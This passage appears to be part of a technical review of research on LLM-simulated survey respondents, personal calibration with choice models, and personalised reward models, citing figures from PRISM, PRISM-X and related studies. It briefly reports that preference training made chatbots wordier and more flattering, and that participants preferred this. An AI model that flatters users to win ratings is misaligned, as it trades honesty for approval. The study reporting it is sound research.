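A stricter test is to predict answers that don't exist yet. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions in July 2026, before the Baltimore Area Survey put the questions to 1,161 residents. Each of the 1,271 simulated respondents had the profile of someone from the 2025 survey, including 258 earlier answers. The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of the model, one on 85 people's answers from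 2024 and the other on 85 people's from 2025.

| | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, 2025 | Fine-tuned, 2024 | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of question averages | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | |
| Rank correlation of question variances | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 | |
| Average variance, on a 0–1 scale | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The second row shows how well the model ranked the questions by how much they would divide people. Only the fine-tuned versions passed the significance threshold set in advance. Bafna and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recovered the ranking of the variances but left their level too low. The evidence that it recovered the ranking is thin, because the rise from 0.31 to 0.44 on 22 questions could easily be chance, and 0.44 is well below the 0.92 agreement between two random halves of the human sample. The average variance came fairly close to the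 human level, but individual questions could still be far off. The simulated distributions differed significantly from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions without fine-tuning and on at least 21 with it.

For example, without fine-tuning, 85% of the simulated respondents walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of the real ones, and fine-tuning hardly narrowed the gap. The simulated respondents' profiles contained plenty of personal information, but apparently little of it was relevant to walking. The 2026 survey questioned a new sample of residents, so the test doesn't show whether the model could predict particular people's answers.

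### Adding lasting disagreements to the profile

Random draws can widen the spread of answers, but they don't give simulated respondents lasting views. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026), Bang, Kim and Min use a four-step method to give each simulated respondent some lasting views that differ from their party's.

1. The researchers add randomly drawn traits to a demographic and political profile. A quarter of the simulated respondents follow politics closely, 35% moderately and 40% rarely. Each also gets a level of importance for six values, such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue relative to people with the same politics. The least engaged depart from their party most often, on about four issues in five, and the most engaged never do.
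2. The model answers each question, and the researchers record its token probabilities.
3. They sharpen these probabilities so that the same simulated respondent usually gives the same answer twice. This is the reverse of raising the temperature. At their setting of 0.15, a 60–40 split becomes about 94–6.
4. They adjust the answers to match a real table of how Democrats, independents and Republicans answered. If 80% of simulated Democrats support a policy but only 65% of real ones do, the adjustment moves just under a fifth of each simulated Democrat's probability of support to opposition. It keeps their order, so those most likely to support the policy remain so.

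The last step fixes each party's average and spread on every question, so the remaining test is whether answers to different questions correlate as they do among people. Bang and colleagues compared the correlation for every pair of questions between simulated and human answers, then combined the differences into one error. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 open model, on 14 questions about issues such as climate and taxes. Reliability is the agreement between two sets of answers from the same simulated respondents, as a share of the agreement real people showed when asked again after ten days.

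| | Correlation error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Demographic profile | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Demographic profile, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Profile with lasting traits, sharpened | 1.68 | 0.95 |

The ordinary profile appears to do as well as the new method because its simulated respondents gave inconsistent answers, which weakened correlations that would otherwise have been far too strong. When sharpening made the answers consistent, the error rose by half. The added traits kept the error low, and replacing them with hobbies and daily routines raised it to 2.10, so a longer prompt can't explain the improvement.

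At equal reliability, the method had the lowest error on all three American surveys with both Qwen and Google's Gemma 4. With GPT-6.1 Sol, telling the model that people hold mixed views gave a lower error than the method did, once both had been matched to the party tables. Those tables came from the other half of the same survey, which is a closer match than most users would have.

This approach is attractive for a homogeneous sample because the traits vary even when the demographics don't. But the traits are random, so they don't match those of particular people.

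### A trained module for each demographic value

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, published in October, take demographics out of the prompt altogether. They train a small set of extra weights, called a module, for each value of eight demographic variables. One might be for women, another for people in Germany, and another for people with a university degree. To simulate a German woman with a degree, they add the matching modules to the model:

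weights used = original weights + survey module + Σ (importance of the variable × module for its value)

The survey module first learns the answer format from questions with randomly chosen answers, so it contains no opinions. The demographic modules then learn from real people's answers, with all the modules that apply to a person trained together. Using one module for each demographic value, rather than for each combination of values, greatly reduces the training needed. Eight variables with five values each have 390,625 possible combinations but need only 40 demographic modules.

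On the World Values Survey, the method brought simulated distributions closer to the real ones than six alternatives did, with all three models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B). With Ministral, the Wasserstein distance was 0.131, compared with 0.208 for the best alternative, and the improvement was about as large for demographic combinations absent from the training data. On a second collection of surveys, an alternative that writes a life story for each person did better than the method with Ministral.

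Adding modules together assumes that each variable has about the same effect regardless of the others. If religion divides people's views on divorce in one country but not in another, a single religion module can't fully represent both countries. Cao and colleagues suggest adding interactions in future work.

### Why a correct distribution does not identify individuals

Model B reproduces each group's distribution of answers perfectly but doesn't distinguish between its members. If 100 people with the same profile split 50–50 on a policy, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose the 50 supporters. All of them give the same distribution, but only one matches every person's actual answer.

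With Ministral, Cao and colleagues' method cut the distance between distributions by more than a third, but it predicted 47.7% of individual answers correctly, slightly fewer than the best alternative's 49.4%. They warn against using it to infer what an individual believes.

Reproducing the correlations between questions is a harder test, but a method can also pass it without information about individuals. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 language models with a copula, a statistical model that combines each question's distribution with the correlations between questions. They fitted the copula to other respondents, so it had no information about the people it was simulating. On their overall realism score, the copula reached 0.82, the best language model 0.81, and the same people's real answers 0.89.

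Prediction-powered inference doesn't make individual predictions any better at distinguishing between people. In the approval example, the correction lowers the estimate from 62% to 50% by subtracting 12 points from every prediction, so if the model wrongly rated one person as more favourable than another, the corrected predictions still rank them in the wrong order.

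## Calibrating a model to one person

Calibrating a model to one person requires an adjustment specific to that person, whereas correcting a population average moves everyone's prediction by the same amount. The only direct evidence for the individual adjustment is the person's own answers. There are usually few of these, so the main difficulty is deciding how much to conclude from each one.

### A personal offset

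Suppose someone has answered ten questions, on average 8 points above the item means. The simplest adjustment is to raise the predictions for all of this person's other answers. Raising them by the full 8 points would be too much, because ten answers are a noisy guide to how someone answers in general. Statisticians therefore shrink the offset towards zero by multiplying it by

λ = kσ²ₚ / (kσ²ₚ + σ²ₑ)

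Here k is the number of answers seen and σ²ₚ is the variance of people's stable average deviations. The remaining variance, σ²ₑ, includes noise and lasting views on particular questions.

In Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found that the person signal makes up 6.4% of the variance in deviations, which leaves 93.6% for σ²ₑ. With ten answers, λ is 64 / (64 + 93.6), or about 0.41, so the predictions should rise by about 3 points instead of 8. The offset explains a share of the variance equal to λσ²ₚ. The figures below are calculations from these variance shares, not results that Ahn and colleagues report.

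| Answers seen | λ | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.77 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 0.93 | 6.0% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 6.4% |

Shrinkage matters most when there are few answers. After ten answers, the unshrunk offset would raise the average squared error by 3% compared with using no offset, while the shrunk offset lowers it by 2.6%.

The limit is higher where people differ more in their general tendency to give high or low answers. Ahn and colleagues estimate the person share at 13.4% in Peng and colleagues' 19 new studies. At that share, ten answers would explain about 8%, nearly twice what GPT-4.1 explained with a full survey record. However, people answered those questions only once, so part of the 13.4% may reflect a temporary tendency.

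An offset leaves most of the variation unexplained, even with an unlimited number of answers, because it moves all of a person's predictions together. It can't represent someone who is unusually supportive of a higher minimum wage and unusually opposed to rent control. To do better, calibration has to learn which questions a person answers unusually.

### Answers to related questions

One way to learn this is to predict a person's deviation on the target question from their deviations on related questions:

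predicted deviation = b₁ × (deviation on question 1) + b₂ × (deviation on question 2) + …

The researcher estimates the coefficients from other people who have answered every question. In the invented population with two equally large groups, answers about the minimum wage and rent control correlate at 0.31. A single answer about rent control therefore explains 0.31², or about 10%, of the variance in answers about the minimum wage, almost four times as much as ten answers explain through a personal offset.

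In a homogeneous sample from only one of the groups, the correlation is 0.20 and the same answer explains 4%. More answers can make up for this. Ten questions that correlate at 0.20 with the target and with each other explain about 14% together. The shrinkage formula gives the same figure when σ²ₚ is 20 and σ²ₑ is 80, because the personal offset is the case where the questions have very little in common.

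Ahn and colleagues' ridge regression works this way, which is how it extracted more from the survey records than the language models did. A similar idea can also improve the profile given to a language model. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which earlier answers should influence which predictions, and in which direction. In a test of 600 cases from Twin-2K-500, GPT-5.4 nano predicted 57.3% of answers exactly from the full record and 62.3% from the learned representation. Exact matches with the same people's answers in another survey wave rose from 55.8% to 62.6%. A model can also get exact matches by guessing popular answers, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement was specific to each person.

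### Preference weights in choice models

Economists and market researchers have their own way of estimating what one person wants. They ask each person to choose several times between options that differ in price, emissions or other attributes. A choice model assumes that person i values option j at

Uᵢⱼ = βᵢ · xⱼ + random error

where xⱼ lists the option's attributes and βᵢ lists the weights that the person puts on them. Under the standard assumption about the error, the probability of choosing option j is

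exp(βᵢ · xⱼ) / Σ exp(βᵢ · xₗ)

with the sum running over all the options on offer.

The simplest version, the multinomial logit, usually gives everyone the same weights. A mixed logit lets the weights vary between people and estimates their distribution from everyone's choices. *MixDPO* (2026) applies the mixed logit to training AI systems on varied preferences, and reports that researchers have used it for subjects including transport, health care and environmental policy.

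Suppose a heat pump costs £2,000 more than a gas boiler but saves three tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Anna and Beth are neighbours with the same demographics, but they give different weights to money and emissions.

| | Weight on each extra £1,000 | Weight on each tonne saved | Chance of choosing the heat pump | Chance if the prices were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −0.5 | 0.4 | 55% | 77% |
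| Beth | −1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 65% |

Anna and Beth are 35 points apart when the heat pump costs more and only 12 points apart when the prices are equal. The weights thus predict where the two neighbours will disagree, even about options that neither has seen. The weights can also differ between people with identical demographics, so the method remains useful in a homogeneous sample.

Six or ten choices are too few to estimate someone's weights reliably on their own. Hierarchical Bayes, a common way to fit these models, estimates the population's distribution of weights and each person's weights together. It judges a possible set of weights by how well it explains the person's choices and by how common such weights are:

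p(βᵢ | choices) ∝ p(choices | βᵢ) × p(βᵢ)

If half of all households are like Anna and half are like Beth, a household that rejects the more expensive heat pump once has a 64% chance of being like Beth. After three rejections of the same offer, the chance is 85%. As with the personal offset, the estimate starts at the population average and moves away from it as the person's own choices accumulate.

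The last factor, p(βᵢ), is called the prior. It normally comes from earlier customers, but a new product has none. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, took the prior from a language model instead. They asked it, for instance, how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted the reply into preference weights for a choice model to update. They tested this on seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before the choice model was given any of a person's choices, the language model's prior raised accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points compared with an uninformative prior. On a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, it did as well as a prior from a survey of about 6 to 40 people.

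That is useful for a product's first customers, but the language model added little information about individuals. On most of the datasets, a prior based on the task alone worked almost as well as one that also used facts about the person. The language model also greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for plausible ranges, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the choice model could learn from people's choices. Like a σ²ₚ that is too small in the shrinkage formula, a prior that is too narrow means the person's own answers barely change the prediction.

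A prior from a homogeneous sample can fail in the same way for everyone outside that sample. If someone's answers are typically 20 points above the sample's average, then after ten answers an offset with λ = 0.41 will raise the predictions by only about 8 points. The true λ for that sample may be even lower, since similar people probably differ less in their average answers.

### Five earlier choices about heating

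A language model can also try to infer a person's preferences from earlier choices in the prompt. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested this on hypothetical home-heating choices made by 561 people in the United Kingdom. The three experiments covered replacing a gas boiler, energy-saving renovation, and ways of owning or renting the equipment. In each experiment, every person made six choices, each among three options, and the models predicted the sixth. The survey data were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them.

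| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the age and size of the home | 42% | 41% | 37% | 47% |
| Demographics | 41% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| Attitudes and values | 31% | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| Five earlier choices | 48% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| All of these | 38% | 44% | 47% | 72% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a mixed logit model was right 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was the only language model to beat the mixed logit model, and it did so only when the prompt included the person's earlier choices. Adding demographics did not help DeepSeek-R1, and adding statements of attitude made it slightly worse, even though many of them concerned the environment. The earlier choices also brought its overall distribution of answers much closer to the real one, though a significant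 difference remained.

DeepSeek-R1's advantage over the mixed logit may be smaller than the gap between 77% and 60%. The mixed logit figure comes from an unpublished analysis by the same research group, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether that model had used each person's first five choices to estimate their personal weights. If it had not, DeepSeek-R1 had much more information. Wang and colleagues also did not test a rule that repeats each person's most frequent earlier choice. Such a rule might do well, because someone who has picked the gas boiler five times will probably pick it again.

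Arcanjo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both methods the same data on the person's choices. Putting the choices in a language model's prompt was never significantly better than using them to update a choice model, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. A choice model is therefore probably the safer tool when the options have clear attributes. A language model is more attractive when the options are pieces of text, whose relevant attributes nobody has listed.

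### One reward model for many raters

AI developers face that problem when they train chatbots on human preferences. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to score responses so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

An ordinary reward model learns from everyone's comparisons together and gives each response a single score. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

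Suppose 70% of raters choose a detailed response over a short one nine times in ten, while the other 30% choose the short one just as often. In the pooled data, the detailed response wins 66% of the time. The reward model can match this figure even though no rater behaves that way, and a chatbot trained on its scores will tend to write detailed responses for everyone. If the two groups were equally large, both responses would get the same score, as though people didn't care about length.

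A personalised reward model estimates each user's tastes from a few of their comparisons between responses. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which one part of the system turns a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, which the reward model uses to score new responses. *PAL* (2024) instead gives each user an ideal point, a weighted mixture of a few prototype points in a space of possible responses, and predicts that the user will prefer whichever response is closer to it.

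Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler structure:

reward for user u = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_B r_B

The B basic rewards are the same for everyone, and only the weights differ between people. This resembles a choice model that learns its attributes during training. For a new user, the system has to learn only a handful of weights.

In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to predicting survey answers. They train a language model on everyone's answers, keep the main changes this training made to the model, and learn how strongly to apply and combine those changes for each person. Each person then needs about 4,100 numbers per weight matrix, compared with about 524,000 if everyone has a separate module. They report that predictions are at least as accurate as with separate modules. But each person has given only 20 to 40 answers, so even 4,100 numbers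 could easily fit noise, and most of the information used to predict a person's answers has to come from other people.

### Constructed users and real raters

Personalised reward models have worked much better for users whom researchers constructed than for real people. The table shows the share of new comparisons that personalised models and a single model for everyone predicted correctly.

| Users | Comparisons per user | One model for everyone | Personalised |
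|---|---|---|---|
| Two constructed types, one preferring helpful responses and one honest ones (Poddar and colleagues, Llama 2 7B) | 2–8 | 47% | 76% |
| 60 constructed users with opposing tastes (Eldagla and colleagues) | about 240 | 52% | 91% |
| 20 real raters of summaries, new to the model (Bose and colleagues) | 50 | 64% | 67% |
| 200 real raters of chatbot responses (Eldagla and colleagues) | about 225 | 67% | 67% |

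Poddar and colleagues removed the comparisons on which their two types agreed, so a single model could hardly do better than chance. With four constructed types and the smaller GPT-2, the gain shrank to about 8 points (53% to 61%).

Bose and colleagues' best-known result came from PRISM, a 2023 collection of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. For 643 new users, with about four comparisons each, they reported 71% accuracy, against 61% for a single model and 58% to 59% for the two 2024 methods. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the released code. It formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred responses as plain text, so a model could tell them apart by formatting alone. In their tests, fixing the error reduced the method's accuracy from about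 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model. Bose and colleagues told them privately that the error had affected the published figures. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) proposes a later method, using the same two datasets and a similar division of users. If it also reused that code, its PRISM results have the same problem.

Eldagla and colleagues then split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a large preference dataset from five countries, the shared part was 3 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and the personal part didn't help even for the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons each. For people new to the model, personal weights based on five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points less accurate, and with up to 50 comparisons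 they never improved on the shared part.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. When Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, giving two groups opposite preferences, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. Their result doesn't prove that real raters agree, because the raters' tastes could be weaker than the artificial ones or take a form that this kind of model cannot represent. All of these tests also relied on one 2024 reward model to represent the responses.

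Many of the comparisons may contain little information about a user's taste. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user preferred the second. Nearly anyone who knew the answer would have chosen the same way, so the comparison is useful for training a shared model but not for learning how this user differs from others.

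PRISM users differ a good deal in the scores they give. According to *PEARL* (2026), users' average ratings of the same model have a standard deviation of more than 13 points, even for the model on which they agree most. Some of this variation probably comes from some people scoring everything higher than others do. This personal offset cancels out when comparing one person's scores for two responses, so it cannot help predict which response that person prefers.

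Having few comparisons per person also limits calibration. According to *EXACT* (2026), PRISM has about 19.5 comparisons per user, and separate reward models for ten of these users were right only 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the language model. *P-GenRM* (2026) needs only three earlier choices per user, but it writes out an analysis before scoring each response, which takes longer than producing a score directly.

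Choosing questions well can reduce how many are needed. In Poddar and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions that would reveal most about the user gave the same performance with half as many questions. In the heating example, an offer with a £2,000 price difference distinguishes Anna from Beth much better than one with equal prices.

### The same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. In September 2025 they invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, each of whom talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary Llama 3.1, and another received a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were trained further on the 2023 PRISM ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and the other with a learned set of numbers for each participant.

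| Chatbot | Chosen as best after the first response | Rating compared with the ordinary version, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled training, which involves no personalisation. The personal numbers added a small but statistically significant 1.46 points. Training also made the chatbots wordier and more flattering, and participants tended to prefer both. The personalised chatbot kept some of its advantage over the ordinary one after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for response length.

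GPT-4o then played each participant in a repeat of the experiment. Given the participant's profile and actual conversations, it picked the person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings matched the favourite in their rankings 69% of the time. The simulated users ranked the chatbots in nearly the right order overall, but wrongly put the pooled version ahead of the personalised one. Researchers who test personalisation only on simulated users, as many do, could therefore easily get the wrong answer about whether it helps.

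Preferences can also change after a person gives the answers used for calibration. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 47% edited it when given the chance. Seeing the old text first may have encouraged agreement. If, for example, people's current preferences correlate at 0.8 with those of two years ago, the old answers explain only 64% (0.8²) of what they would have explained if nothing had changed.

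Preferences learned from one set of people may not suit another either. Eldagla and colleagues found that the shared part they had learned from PRISM predicted choices in Community Alignment less accurately than the original reward model did. In the heating study, when DeepSeek-R1 had all the available information, it was right about 72% of the time for households with an income above £25,000 but only 63% of the time for poorer ones. There were only 103 poorer households, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

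Personal calibration also requires someone to keep records of identifiable people's answers. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that use information people supply deliberately, for example by rating responses, and 53 to methods that infer it from their demographics, chat history or psychological traits. An organisation can avoid sending the records to an outside company by running an open model on its own computers, which Kinzinger and Hartmann recommend where rules forbid outside services. In the heating study, though, the two small local models were much less accurate than DeepSeek-R1, which Wang and colleagues used through an online service. But DeepSeek-R1's best predictions needed only the age and size of the home and five earlier choices, so the researchers could have left income, education and personal values out of the prompt.
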